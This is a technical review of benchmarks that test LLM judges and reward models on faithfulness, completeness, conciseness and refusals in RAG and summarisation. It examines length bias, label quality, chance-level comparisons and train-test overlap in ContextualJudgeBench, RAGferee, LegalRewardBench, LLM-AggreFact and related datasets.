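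*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites o1's overall score of 55% to support a broader claim, that it is unclear how much judges use the information in their prompts. But o1 did much better when judging the faithfulness of answers to questions, choosing the faithful answer in both orders 84.4% of the time. It probably could not have done this without using the context, unless differences in style were enough to identify many of the winners.

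### Length and the conciseness splits

Judges tend to favour longer responses, so Xu and colleagues tried to keep winners and losers similar in length. In six splits, their average lengths differ by at most 15 tokens. But in the conciseness split for questions, winners average 116 tokens and losers 281, and in the conciseness split for summaries, winners average 77 and losers 118. One sentence in the paper describes these winners as longer, but its table of lengths and its appendix both show that they are shorter.

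The average difference for questions is 165 tokens, although the prompt for adding quotations allowed at most 50 extra words, or roughly 70 tokens. The LLM probably exceeded the limit often.

Length alone therefore seems enough to identify the winner in most of these pairs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) scored each response by summing the log-probabilities that a language model assigned to its tokens. Each extra token normally lowers the total, so the method favours short responses. With this method, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model by current standards, picked the winner on 88.0% of about 50 test pairs from the split, compared with 50% for random guessing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of the pairs in RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward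 models.

The same tiny model scored only 24.0% on completeness for questions, far below chance. Franzone and colleagues attribute this to the same preference for short responses. That can't be the whole explanation if their test pairs resemble the full split, where the losing responses are slightly longer on average (113 tokens, against 98 for the winners). Another possible cause is that an LLM wrote many of the losing responses, since language models often assign high probabilities to machine-written text. If so, this is a form of the generator confound described for RAGTruth.

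The judges that Xu and colleagues tested usually preferred the longer response instead. On conciseness in question answering, 15 of the 20 judges scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's o1 chose the padded response 66% of the time even when the concise response came second, the position that the company's models favoured.

Most of them did much better with a prompt that told them to concentrate on conciseness and left out the other criteria:

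| Judge | Full order of criteria | Conciseness only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7% | 90.6% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 44.7% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.4% | 82.4% |
| o1 | 15.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 46.7% |

The judges may therefore have scored low under the full order even when they could tell which response was more concise. Under that order, conciseness counts only if the responses are equally complete, and a judge may treat faithful quotations from the source as making a response more complete. The paper's prompt defines a complete response as one that addresses every aspect of the question, which both responses should do, but a judge might still give credit for the additional detail.

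The higher scores don't cleanly measure conciseness either, because the shorter prompt also told judges that a response should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for. Picking the shorter response would also give the correct answer for most of the pairs. For o1, the overall average rose from 55.3% to 63.1%, but about six of those eight points came from conciseness for questions, and knowing the criterion made little difference on the other splits.

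The conciseness pairs also make the benchmark's other results on length harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of six strong judges and found that accuracy generally fell as contexts and responses grew longer. For contexts of over 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 64% when responses averaged up to 32 tokens and 21% when they averaged more than 256. Responses in the conciseness split for questions average 199 tokens, compared with 64 to 106 in the other splits, so many of the pairs with long responses must come from the split on which judges did worst. The decline may therefore be due as much to the change of criterion as to the extra reading.

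### Reasons, juries and repeated votes

A judge can reach a correct verdict by applying the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues tested six judges that explain their choices, using GPT-4o to check whether the explanation for each correct verdict relied mainly on the split's criterion. Counting only verdicts that passed this check lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The explanations mostly relied on the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often relied on the wrong one for completeness and conciseness.

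Some of the drop may come from the pairs themselves. In the completeness pairs from LFRQA, the losing response both omits details and adds padding, so a judge that criticises the padding makes a valid point but fails the check. A judge's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The result is still a good reason not to treat the completeness score as a measure of completeness alone.

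Taking the majority verdict of several judges rarely beat the best single judge among them. Xu and colleagues found this both for a jury of three 8-billion-parameter judges and for a jury of three 70-billion-parameter judges. Agreement among the judges was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha barely above 0.2 even on the best split.

A jury with low agreement can still be useful, because independent errors tend to cancel out if each member is usually right. These six judges were too weak for that, with average consistent accuracies between 32% and 51% on their own. The voting rule also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses, and counted a jury vote with no clear winner as wrong.

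Repeated sampling had little effect either. Each judge gave ten verdicts on every pair in each order, with some randomness, and the majority verdict was used. Taking the majority reduces random variation but strengthens any consistent bias, such as a tendency to choose longer responses. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right on a particular pair, the majority of nine independent votes is right 73% of the time. If its chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

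Changing how the judge prepared its verdict helped more, at least for the stronger model. With EvalPlanner, a method in which the judge first writes evaluation criteria for the particular question, GPT-4o's average rose from 45.8% to 51.4%. More than half of the gain came from conciseness for questions, which rose from 12.9% to 37.6%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the same method, falling from 38.8% to 37.4%. RevisEval, which revises one of the responses and uses the result as a reference, raised GPT-4o-mini's average by about four points but lowered its score on unanswerable questions from 22.8% to 12.8%.

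### Stated limits and later scores

Xu and colleagues point out that reusing labels limits the benchmark to what the original datasets covered, especially for faithfulness and completeness, so the findings may not hold for other material. Coverage is even narrower for some parts of the benchmark because few texts were suitable. For example, the 244 conciseness pairs for summaries draw on only 117 contexts. The sources are mainly in English, so the results may not carry over to languages with less text and fewer human labels.

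Their third limit is that the study centres on judges that generate text, because a prompt can give these judges the context and the order of criteria. A reward model returns only a number, and users cannot instruct it to put faithfulness first or easily find out what affected its score. At the time, Xu and colleagues knew of no reward models designed to assess responses based on a source context.

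There appear to be no published scores for the frontier models of 2026, and the results for smaller models from that year are not comparable with the table above. Franzone and colleagues report 58.6% for Qwen3.5-2B and 54.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, using the log-probability method on a test set of 373 pairs, where random guessing scores 50%. The 9B model scored lower than the 2B model and slightly lower than Qwen2.5-0.5B (55.4%), so these figures are probably a poor guide to how well the models would judge if asked to compare the responses.

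Reward models trained for RAG have scored higher. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al., 2025) reports 75.2% for a 24-billion-parameter model, again with a chance level of 50%. The most comparable figure for o1 is the 66.2% from its better single run, rather than its 55.3% consistent accuracy, so the improvement is about 9 points. The RAGferee model beat that run by the most on conciseness for questions (76.5% to 34.1%) and correct refusals (81.6% to 54.0%), but scored lower on faithfulness for questions (87.2% to 90.0%).

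## RAG-RewardBench, RAGferee and LegalRewardBench: pairs labelled by models

A benchmark builder can take an existing set of questions, have current models answer them from retrieved passages, and have LLMs label the answers instead of reusing old human labels. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did this to test reward models. RAGferee (Coman and colleagues) is mainly a training set, and LegalRewardBench (Franzone and colleagues) is for both training and testing.

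### From questions to labelled pairs

For RAG-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues sampled questions from 18 datasets, found passages with six retrievers (including Google Search), and collected answers from 24 models. The questions cover general helpfulness and harmlessness, plus four problems specific to RAG: reasoning across documents, citing precisely, declining when the passages lack the answer, and resisting false passages. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored the answers. The team dropped questions with inconsistent scores, averaged the rest, and paired answers whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points, which produced 1,485 pairs.

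RAGferee starts from about 500,000 web search questions in MS MARCO. Coman and colleagues tried to match the passages behind each human answer to documents in a larger web collection, and relabelled the question as unanswerable if any passage had no match. The remaining passages are often on the right topic, which makes refusals harder to judge, but one of them may still contain the answer.

Fifteen open-weight models answered a sample of 50,000 questions. DeepSeek-V3 then labelled whether each response attempted an answer, addressed the question and kept to the passages. For answerable questions, the winning response addresses the question and is supported by the passages, while the losing response fails one of those criteria. If the question is unanswerable, a refusal wins over an attempted answer. This produced 5,000 pairs, 10% of them on unanswerable questions. The training set has 4,000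 pairs, and the rest are for development and testing.

Coman and colleagues also balanced the generators across winning and losing responses. Each of the 15 models wrote 6% to 7% of the winners and 6% to 9% of the losers, so the generator confound described for RAGTruth should be small here.

LegalRewardBench uses 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. Franzone and colleagues built six sets of ten passages for each question. Three sets contain the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors, none from the same part of the legal handbook as the supporting passage. Four models answered each question from each set, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the 2,400 responses.

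If the supporting passage is present, an attempt to answer beats a refusal, even if the answer is wrong. Between two attempts, faithfulness decides first, then correctness against the reference answer, then completeness. If the passage is absent, a refusal beats an attempt. Of the 3,600 possible comparisons, 2,380 were ties, leaving 1,220 pairs.

### Checks on the labels

Only Jin and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements. A graduate-level annotator labelled 50 pairs from each of the six categories, and the correlation with the LLM labels was 0.84, ranging from 0.74 for reasoning across documents to 0.92 for harmlessness. If the annotator only picked a winner for each pair, and winners were evenly split between first and second position, a correlation of 0.84 would mean agreement on 92% of pairs. The sample contains only questions on which the four LLMs were consistent, so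 the comparison doesn't measure agreement on the harder ones the team dropped.

The same four LLMs were among the 45 models tested on the benchmark. When asked to choose between the two responses, GPT-4o matched the labels on 69.2% of pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash on 64.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini on 59.5%. The best model, Skywork-Critic-70B, scored 78.3%, so helping to write the labels gave the four no obvious advantage. They disagreed surprisingly often with their own pooled scores, perhaps largely because the prompts differed. The scoring prompt set out detailed criteria, while the test prompt asked only which response was better and told the model not to give reasons.

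A test that does not use the LLM labels provides some further support. Jin and colleagues had seven reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to questions from two multi-document datasets, then checked the chosen answers against short reference answers. Reward models that did better on the benchmark's reasoning pairs tended to pick better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80. However, seven models is a small sample, and some of the reasoning pairs come from the same two datasets.

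Coman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements. One of their published examples suggests that they should have. The question in that example is how Oprah Winfrey built schools, and the winning response just copies out the three retrieved passages, which do not explain it. The response is faithful to them, but it neither answers the question nor declines to answer.

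Franzone and colleagues checked their labels by having three more LLMs, rather than people, label all 2,400 responses. When the team rebuilt the pairs from the new labels, 91.7% kept the same winner. Only 1.2% reversed, and the rest presumably became ties.

The overall figure is high mainly because most pairs turn on whether a response is a refusal, which is easy to recognise:

| What decides the pair | Pairs | Same winner under other judges |
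|---|---|---|
| Refusal or attempt | 957 | 99.8% |
| Faithfulness, correctness or completeness | 263 | about 62% |

The second percentage follows by subtraction. If about 955 of the refusal pairs held, only about 164 of the other 263 did. Agreement on faithfulness was also low (Fleiss' kappa 0.379), although 86% of attempted answers were labelled "fully supported", and such an imbalance lowers kappa. The check therefore gives little support to the labels that require careful reading, and no legal expert has reviewed them.

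Refusals are also much shorter than answers, at about 11 tokens compared with about 100. A judge that always picked the longer response would be right on nearly all of the 610 pairs where the answer should win, wrong on nearly all of the 347 where the refusal should win, and right on about half of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 61%.

To remove this cue, Franzone and colleagues had a small model, Ministral-8B, rewrite refusals and losing responses to similar lengths. When they tested the same model on rewritten pairs, training on the original legal pairs raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on the rewritten pairs raised it to 81.8%. Balancing the lengths probably helped, but the model may also have learned to recognise its own rewriting, since it had rewritten the test pairs too.

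### Comparing scores with different chance levels

Coman and colleagues list their 24B reward model at 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench and o1 at 55.3%. The 20-point gap is misleading, because guessing would score 50% for the reward model, which rates each response separately, but 25% for o1, which must pick the better response in both orders.

Under the easier rule, o1's score would be the average of its two runs, which lies between 60.8% and 66.2%. Its better run reached 66.2%, and the other can't have been below 55.3%, because o1 got that share of pairs right in both orders. The reward model's real lead is therefore 9 to 14 points.

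Another option is to rescale both scores so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The reward model then gets 0.50 and o1 gets 0.40. But this assumes that a judge with no useful information makes a new random guess each time. A judge that always chooses by an irrelevant feature, such as length, scores 50% under both rules, and rescaling would make it look better as a pairwise judge than as a reward model.

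An experiment with one base model shows how much the scoring rule could matter. Coman and colleagues also trained the 24B model on the same pairs to name the better response instead of giving scores, and its consistent accuracy was 50.4%. If its choice changed with the order on all the remaining pairs, its average accuracy over both orders would be 50.4% plus half of 49.6%, or 75.2%, the same as the reward model's score. It probably chose the worse response in both orders on some pairs, in which case the reward model was better, but the size of the difference is unknown without the number of switches.

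An average can also be hard to interpret when it combines tasks with different chance levels. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested judges on long documents, using automatic measures to rank the responses. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two responses, 16.7% when ranking three and 4.2% when ranking four. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9% on the overall average of these tasks, slightly above the 37.5% listed for guessing, but its results on pairs ranged from 37.1% for code to 84.4% for learning from examples in the prompt.

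### Training and testing without the source context

Coman and colleagues trained four reward models with and without the retrieved passages. With them, the models scored 70% to 75% on ContextualJudgeBench. Without them, the scores were 52% to 57%, about the same as those of reward models trained on general preferences. The results for the 24B model were:

| Split | Trained with context | Trained without context |
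|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 81.6% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 87.2% | 72.8% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Completeness, questions | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Completeness, summaries | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Conciseness, questions | 76.5% | 59.6% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 57.0% | 43.0% |

Unanswerable questions account for almost half of the overall drop, largely because 90% of the training questions were answerable. Without the passages, a model has little basis for distinguishing the unanswerable ones, so it does best by nearly always preferring an answer.

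For the models trained without context, Coman and colleagues removed the passages and also formed the training pairs without using the label for whether the passages supported an answer. Part of the drop may therefore come from the different pairs rather than the missing passages. Training on the original pairs with only the passages removed would separate the two effects.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward model for RAG needs training examples in which the context matters, but it does not show how many of the benchmark's pairs require the context. The model trained without the context still picked the faithful answer for 72.8% of questions, perhaps by relying on style or its own knowledge. A more direct test would be to hide the context from a trained judge and measure how far its score falls.

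Coman and colleagues ran that test on RAG-RewardBench. Without the passages, four general reward models lost only 3 to 5 points overall, and the best still scored 70.0%. They concluded that the benchmark may measure general response quality more than how well the passages support a response.

The results by category suggest a more specific explanation. Without the passages, the general models lost about 8 points on helpfulness, reasoning and citation, so the context mattered there. They gained 1 to 6 points on average on harmlessness, refusals and false passages, which hid much of the loss in the overall score. The RAGferee models, trained to follow the context, gained so much on these last three categories that they did better overall without the passages.

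In two of these categories, following the passages can lead a judge to the wrong response. In the pairs with false passages, the correct response is the one that doesn't follow them, which puts factuality ahead of faithfulness. In the harmlessness pairs, it is the one that withholds private or harmful material found in the passages. When Coman and colleagues hid the passages from the 24B model, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 70.1% on the pairs with false passages and from 47.7% to 81.3% on the harmlessness pairs.

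Some labels also favour true statements that the passages do not support. In one example, the question is who wrote the screenplay for *Up*, and the passages do not give the answer. The winning response correctly names Bob Peterson and Pete Docter, but cites a passage that mentions neither. The losing response says the passages do not name the screenwriter, although it also speculates about someone else. A judge assessing faithfulness could reasonably prefer the losing response.

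### Shared questions and contexts

A judge can also score well because its training data overlaps with the test. RAGferee and RAGTruth both take their questions from MS MARCO, and ContextualJudgeBench includes pairs from RAGTruth. Coman and colleagues do not describe any step to remove shared questions.

RAGferee's training set probably shares very few questions with RAGTruth. It has 4,000 questions from a pool of about 500,000, so if RAGTruth's 989 questions came at random from the same pool, about eight would be in both. RAGferee's 24B model beat the best general reward model in the comparison, a 27B model from Skywork, by 15.5 points overall (75.2% to 59.7%). The split that contains RAGTruth's questions contributed only 1.3 of those points, so even a much larger overlap could not explain the result. Correct refusals contributed 7.3 points and conciseness for questions 4.2.

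The legal study gives more reason for concern, because Franzone and colleagues trained on ContextualJudgeBench itself. They split it into 1,600 training pairs and 400 test pairs, and kept the 373 test pairs that fitted their length limit. After training on the 1,600 pairs and the rewritten legal pairs, Ministral-8B's score on the test pairs rose from 56.8% to 72.7%. The team kept all pairs from the same question together when splitting LegalRewardBench, but they don't describe doing so for ContextualJudgeBench.

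Some contexts in ContextualJudgeBench appear in several pairs. The 244 conciseness pairs for summaries use only 117 contexts, so at least 128 pairs share a context with another pair. In a random 80/20 split, if a test pair shares its context with one other pair, the other pair will be in the training set about 80% of the time. The model may therefore have been trained on the test document, and perhaps on the winning summary as well. Splitting by context would prevent this.

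It would not remove the similarities in how the benchmark's builders made the pairs. For example, all the refusals have the same style, which a model could learn from the training pairs and recognise in the test. Ministral-8B's score on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 78%. Training on ContextualJudgeBench alone also raised the same model's score on the legal pairs from 59.3% to 67.6%, which is evidence of more general learning.

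RAG-RewardBench and ContextualJudgeBench may overlap too. About 20% of RAG-RewardBench's pairs (302) use questions from ASQA or RobustQA, the source datasets for QA-Feedback and LFRQA. Anyone who trains on one benchmark and tests on the other should first remove any questions they share.

### Choosing between model and human labels

Model labels are much cheaper than human ones. Coman and colleagues used 256 GPU-hours to label the answers to 50,000 questions. LFQA's experts spent at least 15 minutes on each pair. At that rate, people would need at least 1,250 hours to compare just the 5,000 pairs that RAGferee kept, although its answers may be quicker to read. The lower cost also makes it practical to repeat the work as generators improve. LegalRewardBench has answers from models released in 2025 and 2026, while all of RAGTruth's original answers date from 2023.

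Human labels are more independent of the judges under test than LLM labels. If several LLMs miss the same unsupported statement, the label they agree on is wrong, and a better judge loses points for detecting the statement. Dropping questions on which the LLMs disagree does not remove these shared mistakes. People make shared mistakes too, as the rechecks of RAGTruth showed, but these are less likely to match the judges' mistakes.

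ContextualJudgeBench gives a rough measure of how well training on model labels carries over to human labels. The table groups the benchmark's splits by what their verdicts are based on and compares the two reward models from the previous subsection.

| Basis of verdicts | Pairs | Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written responses (refusals) | 500 | 56.0% | 87.0% | 31.0 points |
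| Mixture (other question splits) | 755 | 61.4% | 76.4% | 15.0 points |
| Human labels (summaries) | 745 | 60.3% | 66.0% | 5.8 points |

RAGferee's advantage is smallest where the verdicts are based on human labels. Task type may explain much of this pattern, because RAGferee's training data includes refusals but no summaries. On summaries, its model gained 14.4 points on faithfulness, which DeepSeek-V3 had labelled in the training data, and lost 4.4 points on completeness, which DeepSeek-V3 had not labelled. The model therefore seems to have learned from the faithfulness labels something that people would recognise as faithfulness, even in a task it had not trained on.

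This supports using model labels for training, where a separate test can reveal whether the errors did any harm. In a benchmark, judges are scored against the labels, so errors in the labels change the scores. A sensible compromise is to let models label the clear cases, such as whether a response is a refusal, and pay people to check faithfulness and completeness, including a sample of the cases where all the models agree.

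## LLM-AggreFact: merged labels and what rechecking them found

Human faithfulness labels for summaries come from many small corpora, each with its own scale and annotators. Since 2021, several teams have converted these labels to yes or no and merged them into larger benchmarks. The team that trained the fact-checking model MiniCheck built one of these, LLM-AggreFact, from 11 labelled sets, including RAGTruth. All its labels are pointwise. A benchmark builder who derives pairs from them inherits the annotators' mistakes and the side effects of the conversion to yes or no.

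### How the labels came together

Most of these corpora label "factual consistency", which here means faithfulness. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared nine of them, all based on news articles from CNN/DailyMail or XSum (a dataset of one-sentence summaries). Four of the nine show how much the labelling varied. The last column of the table gives the rule that later benchmarks used to reach a verdict on the whole summary, as described in *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) and *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026).

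| Corpus | Annotators | What they recorded | Kappa | Faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Three of its authors, plus five crowdworkers | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole summary | 0.70 | Every annotator gave 5 |
| FRANK | Three crowdworkers | Types of error, by sentence | 0.53 | Most annotators found no error |
| QAGS | Three crowdworkers | Yes or no for each sentence | 0.34 (XSum), 0.51 (CNN/DailyMail) | Every sentence passed |
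| CLIFF | Two experts | Marked words | 0.35 (XSum), 0.45 (CNN/DailyMail) | No word marked as an error |

CLIFF's annotators also had a separate label for words that draw on world knowledge. A yes-or-no verdict has no such category, so true information that a summary adds must count as either supported or unsupported.

SummaC merged six corpora in 2021. The share of summaries labelled faithful ranged from 6.6% in Polytope to 90.6% in SummEval, so Laban and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy and set a separate threshold for each corpus. A judge that compares two responses with each other needs no threshold, but both responses have to come from the same source text. Otherwise, the judge could often pick the response labelled faithful just by recognising which corpus each came from.

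AggreFact followed in 2022 with nine corpora, five of them from SummaC. It labels Polytope differently from SummaC. Polytope's annotators marked omissions and unnecessary additions as well as false statements, and SummaC counted all of these as inconsistencies. *QAFactEval* (2021) relabelled the summaries with omissions or additions as consistent because they mostly copied the article, and AggreFact did the same. In a "faithfulness" pair derived from SummaC's version, the losing summary could therefore be faithful but leave something out.

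AggreFact also dropped CoGenSumm, the only corpus in SummaC designed for ranking pairs of summaries. SummaC had already split the pairs into single items, but Tang and colleagues left the corpus out because both summaries in a pair could be consistent, or both inconsistent, which did not suit a benchmark for detecting errors.

While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled differently in two corpora. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and the set of XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues. FRANK contains about 1,000 XSum summaries, so if all of them are also in the other corpus, the two sets of annotators disagreed on about 10%. Tang and colleagues settled the 100 cases themselves but decided against relabelling on a larger scale, to avoid having several versions of the same dataset in circulation.

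LLM-AggreFact, from 2024, appears to keep only AggreFact's summaries by newer models such as BART and PEGASUS, and adds nine sets of claims, answers and dialogue summaries. Many of its items are single sentences or claims cut from a longer response, so a benchmark builder who wants pairs of competing responses usually has to go back to the original corpora. Its LFQA set contains answer sentences labelled as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and is different from the LFQA set of expert preferences described earlier. LLM-AggreFact counts partial support as unsupported.

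### SummEval and FRANK: one objection, opposite verdicts

Suppose three annotators check a summary. Two find nothing wrong, and the third objects to one phrase. If they score it 5, 5 and 4, the summary counts as unfaithful under SummEval's rule, but under FRANK's it counts as faithful because the majority found no error.

The two rules produce different mistakes. If each annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a faithful summary, SummEval's rule mislabels it 14% of the time and FRANK's less than 1%. If each annotator has a 60% chance of noticing a real error, SummEval's rule detects it 94% of the time and FRANK's 65%. Both calculations assume annotators err independently, which is optimistic. Pairs derived from SummEval are therefore more likely to have a loser that is actually faithful, while pairs from FRANK are more likely to have a winner with an overlooked error.

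Both rules also discard information about how serious a summary's errors are. A SummEval summary with scores of 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one with three scores of 1. FRANK's conversion drops each error's type and the sentence it occurred in, which a benchmark builder could have used to select pairs with one clear error.

Results on another corpus suggest that the strict rule penalises reasonable verdicts. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) used SummaC's procedure on DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries that three annotators each scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 judged 81% of the summaries with an average score between 4 and 4.5 to be consistent. SummaC's rule labels all summaries in this range unfaithful, so it would count those verdicts as errors, although the paper's discussion treats "consistent" as the right class for scores this high. Pairing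 only summaries with widely different ratings, the usual precaution, would avoid such cases.

### GPT-4's objections to AggreFact

Laban and colleagues also checked AggreFact's labels for summaries by newer models. GPT-4 judged 101 summaries unfaithful that the benchmark labels faithful. An annotator read GPT-4's explanation for each and found that 80 identified a real error. The paper concludes that at least 6% of the labels are wrong, though its introduction says above 7%. Eighty of the 1,117 test summaries by these models would be 7.2%.

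The recheck casts doubt on the published ranking of detectors. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 73.6% on these summaries, slightly below the 76.0% of DAE, a specialised checker. But four-fifths of the GPT-4 alarms that had been counted as false turned out to be correct. Nobody checked DAE's in the same way, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

The audit covered only summaries that the benchmark labelled faithful and GPT-4 did not, so it could not find errors that GPT-4 missed or faithful summaries labelled unfaithful. In pairs derived from these labels, its results concern the winners, which are the summaries labelled faithful. If the winner also contains an unsupported statement, the pair may be a tie, or the supposed loser may even be better.

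In response, the team built a new benchmark, SummEdits. An annotator first confirms that a summary is faithful and well written. A person or an LLM then makes many small edits to it, and the same annotator labels each edited version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The annotator has already read the document, so each further label takes little effort, and the estimated agreement between annotators is about 0.9. The method suits pairs well because two edited versions of one summary, one faithful and one not, differ by only a few words and have nearly the same style and length. However, the errors come from deliberate edits, and a summarisation model may make different ones.

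### Relabelling part of TRUE

TRUE, another merged benchmark from 2022, combines 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked one dataset for each of these four tasks, using 160 items from each. They had four LLMs label every item with four different prompts, and averaged the results. Two of the authors then reread the items on which this ensemble disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. This made the check fairer than one in which the reviewer starts from a model's argument.

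| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagreed | Label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

By these rates, the ensemble disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels, and 84 of those labels (46%) were wrong. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

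MNBM is TRUE's name for the summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues. Their trained annotators had a kappa of 0.80, but 27 of the 160 labels in the rechecked sample were wrong. Only 10.6% of MNBM's summaries are labelled faithful. If the sample is typical, that is about 17 of the 160, so at least 10 of the wrong labels were on summaries marked unfaithful. An item from BEGIN was also wrongly labelled "inconsistent". Its source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the response says that she is the nominee in 2016.

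Correcting the labels changed the models' scores considerably. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. AUROC compares faithful items with unfaithful ones, so it amounts to pairwise accuracy on derived pairs, except that the two items usually have different sources. The rise suggests that wrong labels could lower a good judge's score in a pairwise test by about 12 points.

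Part of the rise comes from the design, however. The experts reread only the items on which the ensemble had disagreed with the label, so each correction turned one of the ensemble's mistakes into a correct answer. GPT-4o's AUROC also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, although it was not in the ensemble. But GPT-4 was one of the ensemble's four models, and GPT-4o probably gives many of the same answers. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the team had fine-tuned on original labels from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

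Nahum and colleagues paid crowdworkers with minimal qualifications to relabel 100 items from each dataset, with three workers per item. The workers' agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.07), so using more crowdworkers would not necessarily have fixed the labels.

### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, rechecked a sample from 14 benchmarks. Eleven were the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The other three were SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and Hover and CoverBench, which require more complex reasoning. The team narrowed the items down in four steps:

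1. An LLM read each statement without its source and removed those that were too vague to check, about 42%. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation", which does not make clear what "this" is. A program then removed near-copies of the source, another 3%. After balancing supported and unsupported labels, the team had 1,749 items.
2. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) checked each item. On 40% of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the label.
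3. GPT-4o-mini assessed the reasons that the models gave, using separate prompts for completeness, logical coherence and soundness. The team kept 344 items on which the reasons passed all three tests.
4. Two of the authors reviewed each of these. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models.

Of the 1,749 items, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. The cleaned benchmark, ClearFacts, has the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous items removed. The ambiguous items became GrayFacts.

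Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 items, so the cleaning missed any mistake that all four LLMs shared with the annotators. It also missed wrong labels that a model had rejected for poor reasons. The two percentages are therefore probably too low for this sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying them to the full benchmarks, because the first step had already removed many unclear statements and changed the balance of labels. In a separate test of that step, the LLM rejected 85 of 100 RAGTruth statements but only 6 of 100 from Reveal, a set of reasoning steps. Statements cut from a longer answer often depend on the sentences before them, a problem that pairs of whole responses don't have.

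The reviewers may also have leaned towards the models. Their task was to decide whether a model's written reasoning was correct, so they began by reading a persuasive case against the label. They initially agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the items and reviewed many of the disagreements again.

Most of the errors were supported statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. The counts before and after cleaning imply that at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. In the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact, the number of items labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

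SummEval's strict rule may explain part of this, since a single low score is enough to label a summary unfaithful. Balancing the sample also contributes, because it raises the proportion of unfaithful labels. When most summaries are faithful, mislabelling even a few of them as unfaithful can make up a large share of those labels. Derived pairs also rely heavily on unfaithful labels, because each pair needs a worse summary. A corpus with few wrong labels overall can therefore still produce many bad pairs.

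#### MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth

Seo and colleagues ranked nine models before and after cleaning, leaving out the four LLMs that had helped to select the items. Their measure is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the two results. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, but separate scores for the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets give a different picture:

| Model | All 14 benchmarks, before | After | LLM-AggreFact only, before | After |
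|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 88.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 85.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 84.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 81.7 |

MiniCheck ranked second on LLM-AggreFact's own datasets both before and after cleaning, but its lead over o1 there shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3. That lead was no longer enough to offset its poor results elsewhere, such as on CoverBench, where it scored 60.0 after cleaning and o1 scored 81.9. The finding therefore reflects both wrong labels and the choice of tasks in the average. The models in third to sixth place were also less than two points apart.

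The selection of items may also have contributed. The authors used general LLMs to choose which labels to recheck, and other general LLMs are more likely than a specialised checker to disagree with the same labels. The authors did not recheck labels that all four LLMs accepted, even if MiniCheck had correctly rejected them.

#### What makes an item ambiguous

The most common causes of ambiguity in GrayFacts were incomplete or indirect context (38%) and wording with more than one meaning (30%). Another 20% of the items depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Rounding accounted for most of the rest.

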